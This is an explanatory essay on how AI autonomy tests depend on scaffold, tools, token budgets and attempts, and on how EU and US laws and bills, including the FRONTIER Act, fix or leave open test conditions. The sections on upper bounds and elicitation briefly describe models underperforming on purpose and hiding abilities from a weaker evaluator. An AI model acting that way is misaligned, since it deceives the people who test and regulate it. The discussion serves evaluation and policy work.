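# What a legal test of AI autonomy must hold fixed: scaffold, tools, attempts and inference budget

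## What an autonomy test measures and what it must hold fixed

An autonomy test is an experiment in which a tester gives an AI model a task, such as repairing a faulty program or training a small neural network, leaves it to work alone, and checks the result. AI developers, government institutes and non-profit evaluators all run these tests. The results are starting to matter in law because some statutes and proposals would place extra duties or bans on models that "can act autonomously", and someone has to determine which models those are.

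The result of an autonomy test depends a good deal on how the tester sets it up. A model might finish a job with a web browser and a week of computing time but fail it without them. The test configuration is everything a test holds fixed besides the model and the tasks: the software around the model, its tools, its budget, the number of tries, any extra training beforehand and any human help. A capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which legal duties begin, cannot be more definite than the configuration used to measure that ability.

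Here is an invented clause, made up purely as an illustration:

> A model can act autonomously if it completes, unassisted, tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

A tester would have to make about nine decisions before applying it, although it looks precise and contains a number. Those decisions are easier to understand once you know how a test works.

### The model and its scaffold

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or run a program. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It consists of the loop, the prompts, the memory handling and the connections to tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

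*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest loop still in common use. In one set-up, the model answers questions using Wikipedia and has three actions. A search fetches the first five sentences of a page, a lookup finds the next sentence containing a given phrase, and a finish command submits the answer. Suppose the question is whether Uppsala University is older than the University of Copenhagen. The scaffold sends the model the question and a few worked examples of the format. The model writes a short thought, saying that it needs two founding dates and will start with Uppsala, then writes an action, a search for Uppsala University, and stops. The scaffold extracts the action, runs the search, adds the five sentences to the end of the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model, which completes one turn. On the next turn, the model has Uppsala's founding date,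 1477, and searches for the University of Copenhagen. On the turn after that, it can compare 1477 with 1479 and finish.

At turn $t$, the model sees a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the sequence of observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action based only on that context. Yao and colleagues count thoughts as actions too. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context, where the model can use it later.

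Newer scaffolds do much more than this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six jobs: presenting the surroundings to the model, choosing what goes into its context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and progress, and checking the work. Testers who evaluate an agent are therefore evaluating a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

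This is awkward for the eight-hour clause, which is about a model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes two places to draw an agent's boundary. If the agent is the bare model, a new scaffold is just a new input, and only fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) makes it a different agent. If the agent is the whole deployed system, any change of prompt, scaffold or tools makes it a different one. A lawmaker who regulates "models" presumably means the bare model. But nobody can test a bare model on an eight-hour programming job, because it can't edit or run the program without a scaffold.

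### Tokens, budgets, attempts and verifiers

A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. Because the scaffold sends back the full history on every turn, the total number of tokens the model reads grows much faster than the history itself. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 200,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has read $2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100)$ tokens, or about 10 million. A tester who counts everything the model reads will therefore report about fifty times as many tokens as one who counts the history once. Anyone who writes a token limit into a rule has to specify which count applies.

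Many models also run out of context window at 200,000 tokens. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold has the model summarise the history and then starts a fresh context from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Compaction loses details, but without it or a similar method, a long job stops when the window fills up, however much money the tester was willing to spend.

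The inference budget is the limit on the tokens, money, steps or time a model may use on a task during a test. An attempt is one complete run at a task from a fresh start. A tester can put the same budget into one long attempt or divide it among several short ones. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a long attempt gives the agent room to explore and repair its own mistakes, while several short ones raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

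A test also has a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish a correct result from a wrong one. For software, it is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the tester needs to check whether the reservation exists in the database. If the tester lets the agent see the verifier's result during the run and try again, the verifier also helps the agent, which makes the test different and easier.

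*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test configuration in detail that a reader would probably not guess from a summary that said "five attempts". For one set of command-line tasks, the model ran in a ReAct-style scaffold with two tools, a command shell and Python. Each attempt had a budget of 10 million tokens, including input, output and reasoning tokens, and compaction began when the context passed 130,000 tokens. Each task got five attempts in each of the experiment's two versions, and unit tests checked the answers. The model could submit up to 999 answers within a single attempt. In one version it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and in the other it received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved the answer.

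### Time horizon

The eight hours in the clause come from a common way of expressing results, the "time horizon". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes one for each model it measures. It is the length of task at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Contractors attempt each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as its length, though some lengths are estimates. The agent attempts each task in six independent runs under token and time limits. METR then fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50% or 80%.

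The curve is a logistic one. Success falls as the logarithm of human time $t$ rises:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

Here $a$ reflects how good the model is and $b$ how sharply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the $t$ at which $a - b \ln t = 0$. For 80%, the expression must equal $\ln 4$, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by $4^{-1/b}$. If $b = 1$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has a two-hour horizon at 80%.

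A time horizon measures how hard a task is, in human hours. It is very often mistaken for the length of time an agent can run on its own, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model could pass an eight-hour test in forty minutes, or run for three days and fail a task that takes a person twenty minutes. A note from METR (2026), written by one of the original work's main authors, describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at that success rate. Because the labour must be serial, METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out.

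The human completion times also depend on who is timed and how the times are averaged. If one contractor needs four hours for a task and another needs sixteen, the geometric mean is eight hours and the ordinary average is ten. METR's contractors are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task as a new hire would, without knowing the project. Someone who knows the project might finish an "eight-hour" task in a morning. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a lawmaker who adopts the resulting number is relying on a measure drawn mostly from those fields.

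METR could at least measure an eight-hour threshold. In May 2026 it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR has since published, adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

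### The blanks in the eight-hour clause

Suppose two honest testers, A and B, agree on the tasks, agree on how long they take a person, and apply the clause to the same model. They can still disagree at any of these points:

- Scaffold: A runs the model in a bare ReAct loop, where it loses the thread halfway through, and B runs it in a commercial coding agent that keeps notes on file, where it finishes.
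- Tools: A's agent has no internet access and gets stuck on a missing software library, which B's agent downloads in a few seconds.
- Tokens or money: A stops every run at one million tokens, while B pays for fifty million and sees the solution turn up at thirty.
- Clock time: A reads "eight hours" as a deadline for the model too, and cuts off a run that B would have left going overnight.
- Attempts: A allows one attempt at each task, whereas B allows ten and counts the task as complete if any of them works.
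- Success rate: the model completes six tasks in ten, which is enough for A, but B thinks "completes" has to mean at least nine.
- Fine-tuning: A tests the model exactly as the developer ships it, and B first trains it on a few hundred worked examples of similar jobs.
- Human help: the agent stops to ask which of two files it should edit, and A stays silent, while B answers and still calls the run unassisted because any employee may ask a question.
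- Number of copies: A runs one copy, and B lets it start twenty subagents (further copies, or other models, that each take part of the job) and treats the whole team as one model.

All the choices in this list are legitimate, but B's are mostly more generous, and a tester who made all of them could easily put a model over the threshold when A had found it well below. The success rate and the number of attempts are especially easy to confuse, since a model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt may still have a good chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (written pass@10) and almost no chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10).

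### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If B watches the model complete the tasks, then the model can complete them, even though it failed in A's runs. A successful test therefore shows the least the model can do, which is a lower bound on its capability. A failed test doesn't establish an upper bound, because the model might still succeed under other conditions.

$S(M, c)$ is the success rate of model $M$ on eight-hour tasks in configuration $c$. A test measures $S$ at one $c$. Taken literally, a model "can" do these tasks if $S$ is high enough in at least one configuration. One good result shows that it can, but to show that it cannot, the tester would have to rule out every configuration, including scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Philosophers reach much the same conclusion from the meaning of the word. On one account, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025)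 adopts, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and a test observes only what the system did during the test.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no method based on observing behaviour can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's full capabilities, and more training or a better scaffold may later turn a failure into a success. A model might also learn a missing skill from material it reads during the task, or underperform on purpose. METR (2024) makes the weaker claim that it is hard to bound what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Mahran attributes part of the problem to the tester. If a model can draw finer distinctions than its evaluator, it can still give exactly the answers a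 weaker model would, and those answers would then contain no evidence of the difference.

A legal threshold still seems to need an upper bound on what a model can do. A lower bound is enough to impose duties, because a pass shows that the model can do the work. But a threshold also exempts models. When a regulator exempts a model because it failed the eight-hour test, the regulator is assuming that the model cannot do the work, but the evidence shows only that it did not do the work in configuration $c$. If the regulator accepts any $c$, a developer who wants to stay under the threshold has an incentive to choose one in which the model performs poorly.

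A lawmaker can change what the clause requires, and there are three competing views on how to do it. The first is to keep the literal meaning of "can" and require testers to get as close as possible to the most a model can do by using the best available elicitation, which means drawing out its capabilities through better prompts, scaffolds, tools, budgets or training. The second is to give up on measuring that maximum and define the threshold as a score in a single reference configuration, which the regulator publishes and applies to every model. The third is that "can" makes no sense without specifying for whom, so the law should define capability by who is using the model and what they can spend.

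## What existing laws and drafts say about test conditions

Most laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use training compute rather than a capability test to decide which models they cover, so they avoid the disagreement between testers A and B. California's SB 53 and the main bill in Congress both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records, and the figure doesn't change if somebody later gives the model a web browser.

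Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the bill's compute threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might escape it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, initially sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP combined with a minimum level of revenue or research spending. It also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Lawmakers who adopt a capability threshold will need a test configuration. Existing laws and drafts contain some wording on autonomy that they could borrow, but specify very few test conditions.

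### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes a set amount. The European Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

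Autonomy is a factor in the second route. Point (e) of the annex in the EU AI Act covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The European Commission's guidance on AI agents says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. A model could therefore be placed in the class partly because of how autonomous it appeared in a test.

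The words about tools are hard to apply because they treat tools as a property of the model, like its size, although tools belong to the scaffold. They might refer to the tools in the provider's own product, those it offers to paying developers, or anything a customer could plug in. A provider could release a chatbot without tools, and its customers could have it running shell commands within an hour.

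Point (e) also gives support to both testers on fine-tuning. Its reference to the number of tasks a model can do without additional training favours tester A, who tests the model as shipped. Its reference to how well the model adapts to new and distinct tasks gives some support to B, who trains it first. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so the Commission can presumably weigh both results. That is a reasonable way for an official body to decide one case, but it is much less useful to a provider trying to predict the decision.

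The Commission could fill these gaps without a new statute, because Article 52(4) of the EU AI Act empowers it to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Such an act looks like the natural place for a reference configuration if the EU wants one.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains more detailed rules on testing and gives providers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Following it is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and the Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties began on August 2, 2026. The relevant chapter applies only to the few providers whose models already count as posing systemic risk, so it governs how they test those models and has no direct role in deciding which models belong in that category.

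According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of that chapter requires elicitation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. They must also match the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the context in which the provider expects people to use the model. The examples include adapting test-time computation, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

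This combines two views, that testers should use the best available elicitation and that capability depends on the user, which can lead to very different test configurations. A small fraud gang may have a free scaffold and a few thousand dollars, while a state intelligence service can assign a team of engineers for months. The expected use might be a customer-support product with three tools and a person on call. Because the appendix sets a minimum ("at least"), the safest reading for a provider is that its tests must match the strongest of these configurations. But a provider that thinks only the fraud gang is a realistic threat could argue for a much cheaper test.

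The appendix also gives no number of tokens or attempts. The Institute compared eight developers' practices against the appendix and counted both flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests as ways of adapting test-time computation. One longer attempt and five separate ones are different test conditions, but a provider could cite the same wording in the Code to justify either.

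The Code is more helpful on what counts as the model. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models and excludes AI systems, but its signatories accept that risk assessment should take in the system architecture, other software and inference computing that they can reasonably foresee. A model's provider therefore has to consider the scaffolds people are likely to put around it. Tester A could hardly defend a bare ReAct loop under this principle if everyone was already using the model inside a commercial coding agent.

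### "No meaningful human oversight"

In US law, autonomy mostly appears in descriptions of harm. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* sets out this requirement in full. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One type of incident is a model engaging in certain conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in the words of a California State Assembly analysis.

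New York and Illinois have modeled their laws on California's. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits that Illinois requires.

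The oversight phrase is a poor basis for a capability threshold because it describes what people were doing during an incident. Suppose an agent broke into a hospital's servers while the engineer responsible for it was asleep. There was probably no meaningful oversight, even if the agent was a fairly weak model that got lucky. If the engineer had approved each step, there would have been oversight, even if the model could have done everything alone. After an incident, a regulator can apply the phrase by asking who was watching and whether they could have stopped it. To apply it before release, a tester needs a separate rule for how capable the model must be without human help.

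The state laws leave that rule to the developer, who explains in the framework how it assesses the risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising the model's capabilities before release. In the same endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic argued that the law should require more detail about tests and evaluations. That would help outsiders notice that one developer allowed ten attempts and another allowed one, but developers could still choose different numbers.

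Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as audits of the developer's compliance. An auditor can therefore catch a developer that ran weaker tests than it promised, but it is less clear what the auditor could do if weak tests were all the developer had promised.

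### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in July 2026. In September 2026, LegiScan listed it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's, though the wording differs. It covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

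The bill does not specify a scaffold, tool list, token budget or number of attempts. Large developers would set their own risk thresholds and assess their models against them. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan with the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would judge whether the plan is adequate, and would have 180 days from enactment to write regulations, including minimum requirements for assessments.

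Supporters regard this openness as a strength. In a statement welcoming the bill, Fathom praised it because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute" and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly argues for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law so that the rules can change with the technology. They have a point, since a 2022 statute that prescribed the original ReAct loop would now require testing models in a scaffold that few serious users would choose. The argument is weaker against specifying the configuration in regulations, which an agency can update without going back to Congress.

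Several smaller provisions bear on test conditions:

- The assessment reports must describe the methods used and any limits on the verifier's work, so the government would at least learn what configuration a verifier had chosen.
- The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which nobody can do properly without knowing the original configuration.
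- A verifier could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This gives it a reason to keep its scaffolds and budgets up to date.
- Before making the finding needed for a final emergency order against a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to apply any methods the department had published that bear on the finding. Those methods could include a reference configuration, although nothing in the bill requires the department to publish one.

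The bill also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" where the model did not materially contribute. A developer might invoke this exclusion when a third party's scaffold played a large part in the harm. But an agent's model normally chooses the actions and the scaffold carries them out, so the developer would often struggle to argue that the model's contribution was immaterial.

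If the bill passed, states could not easily fill the gaps, because it would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers to disclose testing "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" for catastrophic risk.

### The Anthropic draft

On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said the bill puts the *Advanced AI Framework* into legislative language but leaves out some of what Anthropic would eventually want in law.

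The draft would also require outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could decide that a verifier's token budget was too small and refuse the licence. Under the draft as Hashim describes it, the department could not do this unless Congress passed another act.

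Hashim cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects self-certified auditors to compete on price and on how little they bother the developer. The worry seems right, because long runs, repeated attempts and custom scaffolds all cost money and make the client's model more likely to cross the threshold. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions on security, containment failure and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act.

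### "Easily modified"

Some proposals would cover a model based on what it could do after a small change. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, used a similar phrase, "could be easily modified". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

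The formula makes some progress on the problem of upper bounds. Recall that $S(M, c)$ is the success rate of model $M$ in configuration $c$, and let $E$ be the set of configurations that people can reach by an easy modification. If the regulator requires a success rate of at least $s$, the model is over the line when

$$\max_{c \in E} S(M, c) \geq s.$$

To exempt a model, the tester now has to rule out only the configurations in $E$, not every possible one. That is still a lot of work, but the tester can at least list them and try the most promising ones.

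The result then depends on what $E$ includes. Writing a better prompt and downloading a free scaffold are surely easy. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is easy for an engineer who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) but impossible for someone who can only use the model through a chat window. A regulator would have to decide whose abilities count, because the formula does not specify this.

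It is also unclear whether a new scaffold counts as a modification. It does not under the narrower of Mahran's two boundaries, the bare model. Sanders and Casar write about a "system", which suggests that prompts and tools count too. The FRONTIER Act contains both ideas. Its emergency orders extend to models whose weights someone has altered, for example through fine-tuning or merging with another model, while its definition of a "substantial modification" includes adding a new feature.

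$E$ also grows over time. A scaffold that takes a specialist team six months to build this year may be free to download next year. A model could therefore be legal at release and illegal eighteen months later, even though its weights have not changed. If the purpose is to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, this is arguably the correct result, but developers will want to know how often they have to retest.

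The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed it as a foundation for understanding a fast-changing field. One advantage of a single government programme is that it could run every model in the same configuration, if the department chose to.

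### The texts compared

| Text | Status | Words on autonomy | Conditions fixed | Conditions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII(e) | In force | "level of autonomy and scalability" | None; tools and extra training are factors to weigh | Whose tools, how much training, all budgets |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2 | Voluntary | General rule on elicitation | State-of-the-art methods that match misuse actors and expected use | Which actors; tokens, attempts, success rate |
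| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | None | Developer chooses its tests |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Effective January 2027 | Similar approach to California | Much as in California | Much as in California; Illinois adds audits |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee, September 2026 | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" | None in the bill | Regulations and verifiers' plans would decide |
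| Anthropic draft | Leaked October 2026 | Provisions on containment failure and automated AI research | No federal standards for evaluators | Self-certified evaluators' methods |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal | "can easily be modified to exhibit" | Easy modifications count | Which changes are easy, and for whom |

### The eight-hour clause under the Code and the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the EU adopted the eight-hour clause and told testers to follow Appendix 3.2. Tester A could no longer defend some of its test conditions. Its bare loop is not state-of-the-art, and cutting off the internet is hard to justify if both criminals and ordinary customers would have it. A's limit of one million tokens also looks too low. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, it allows $5 of computing per run. A fraudster with $1,000 could buy 200 million tokens, enough for four attempts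 of 50 million each, and B's run found the solution at 30 million.

The regulator would still have to decide which fraudster counts as the relevant misuse actor. At the same price per token, an actor with $1 million can buy a thousand times as many tokens as one with $1,000, and a model that scored well below the threshold on the smaller budget might exceed it on the larger one. The required success rate also depends on the actor, because a thief may need a break-in to work only once, while a company that relies on an agent for its accounts needs it to work nearly every time. The clause's requirement that the model work "unassisted" also conflicts with assuming a realistic misuse actor, since a real criminal would willingly answer the model's questions. Someone would have to decide which rule takes precedence.

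Under the FRONTIER Act, A and B could both become licensed verifiers. Suppose a regulation adopted the eight-hour clause but left the test conditions to the verifiers' plans, and the Under Secretary found both plans adequate. A developer with a model near the threshold could then stay below it by hiring A. A would risk losing its licence, because the Under Secretary could revoke it if the catastrophic risks of a model A had verified turned out not to be under control. But someone would first have to discover the failure, perhaps after an accident.

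The Under Secretary could prevent this by specifying a scaffold, a budget, a number of attempts and a success rate in the minimum requirements for assessments. The bill would allow that, and A's and B's results would then be comparable. Congress would also have left an official to choose, by regulation, among the three views on what "can" should mean.

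## The case for testing with the best available elicitation

A threshold for autonomous models is meant to catch models that people could get to do dangerous work. Most people who might try will start only after the developer has finished testing, and they will have months or years with the model and can copy each other's methods. Suppose a regulator exempts a model because it failed the eight-hour test in tester A's bare loop, and a month later a hobbyist publishes a scaffold in which it passes. The exemption was wrong from the beginning, and anyone who relied on it took too few precautions. On this view, testers should put at least as much effort into getting results from the model as outsiders eventually will.

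Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how a weak test could lead a regulator to badly underestimate a model. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Google's Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

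METR adds that a developer could cheat by tweaking a model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation while keeping most of its underlying ability. This is harder to get away with if the tester is actively trying to improve the model's performance.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call improvements that come from outside the base model "non-model gains." These may come from more computing while the model runs, from better scaffolds and tools, or from assets the developer never had, such as a government's classified data on software flaws. Most of these gains cost little compared with training a frontier model, and a good scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it. One of their examples is the complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built with Claude Code in the fall of 2025.

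### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines turn this view into a procedure. The target is the capability that people could probably reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which is less than everything the model could ever do. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, METR's Barnes explains that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while METR is aiming for something more like a protocol. METR's protocol for elicitation goes roughly as follows:

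1. Build a competent agent. Fine-tune the model at least for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. Give it the best available scaffold, including a command line and some way to handle tasks longer than its context window.
2. Run the agent on a development set, a group of tasks that the tester may study and tune against, and find out why it fails.
3. Sort the failures into spurious ones, which have an easy fix that works on nearly any task, real ones, which have no obvious fix, and trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another.
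4. Improve the agent and repeat. Stop when no spurious failures remain and you have either dealt with every major type of failure or dealt with the top five and found new types still appearing.
5. Run the agent on a test set of held-out tasks. If a spurious failure turns up, fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures stand.
6. Write a report that explains the remaining failures, and declare that any safety margin for later improvements is large enough.

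The held-out tasks are there because a tester who tunes prompts on one set of tasks may produce an agent that is good at those tasks and little else. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the held-out set as a warning sign.

Most of the judgment goes into sorting an agent's failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs. METR's spurious failures include refusing on ethical grounds, giving up with plenty of tokens left, and waiting for somebody to approve the next step. An attentive person with no expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and the failure should keep recurring in the same direction. Getting a difficult technical concept wrong is a real failure. An agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens faces a trade-off, since checking less might hurt its performance elsewhere.

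Testers A and B disagreed about whether to answer an agent that asked which of two files it should edit. Under METR's guidelines, asking for help that isn't available counts as a spurious failure, so the tester would train or prompt the agent to decide for itself. The agent might then pass without human help.

METR's example protocol for autonomy evaluations sets numbers for some of the other conditions. The computing budget for a task should be at least twice what human labor would cost. If a skilled person earns $100 an hour, an eight-hour task gets at least $1,600. At the earlier invented price of $5 per million tokens, that buys 320 million tokens, compared with the one million at which Tester A stopped. The protocol also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the exemption. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes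 the threshold, the developer must either rerun all the tasks or treat the model as above the threshold. METR intended the protocol to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars.

Fixable failures can easily decide the result. The example protocol groups tasks into levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as the level before. It adds up the success rates at every level to get a total $L$ and converts that into hours:

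$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

This is simpler than the fitted curve METR now uses. In one of METR's illustrations, a model completes 70% of day-long tasks and gets a horizon of 8.2 hours. If fixable failures had reduced that 70% to 40%, and nothing else had changed, $L$ would fall by 0.3 and the horizon to about 5.4 hours. If the tester left those failures unfixed, the model would fall below an eight-hour threshold and be exempt.

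When METR published its guidelines in 2024, it called them "informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation following them, or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as it expected.

### What the large developers commit to

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how later research would affect the results. It did so because it had found that specific methods go out of date and thought the science of evaluations was too immature to specify an exact buffer.

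Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a fairly definite standard. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", or else act as though the model had crossed it. The current version, in effect since July 8, 2026, sets no specific elicitation standard. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its findings, with some redactions. That promise may well lead to good tests at a company that wants to run them, but a legislature could not copy "significant effort" into the eight-hour clause and expect A and B to agree.

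OpenAI's commitment is mostly about how to interpret a result. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with California's law and the EU Code, treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI adds "appropriate" safety margins and says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, it similarly announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments.

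Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework explicitly included a safety buffer, according to Barnett and Thiergart. Some of the company's researchers have since moved away from trying to find a model's maximum capability. In *Position*, Goemans and colleagues, nine of the eleven of whom work at the company, call the absolute capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". But it is a position paper and does not commit the company to anything.

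### Who does the work, and with what access

The developer is the obvious candidate to run the test, since it has the weights, the computing power and the engineers who know the model best. It also has the most to lose from a high score. An outside tester has less reason to want a low score but may lack the access needed to get the model's best performance.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access. The last column of this table compares them with METR's procedure:

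| Level | Access to the model | Information | How much of METR's procedure a tester could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Prompts, scaffolds and reading transcripts |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune on the tester's own data and see some internal values | Substantial, such as the settings used when the model runs | All of it, given enough time |
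| AL3, "white-box" | Full view of the model's internal states, and custom training methods | Comprehensive, including the design of the developer's scaffold | All of it, plus a better chance of finding hidden abilities |

METR's first step includes fine-tuning, so a tester with only black-box access can't complete it unless the developer supplies a suitably trained version of the model. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* sets a lower minimum. It recommends sharing at least a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and running it without safeguards. Testing this version removes one large source of spurious failures. But the best available scaffold may be one the developer built for its own staff, and Charnock and colleagues put the details of a scaffold's design at the highest level of disclosure.

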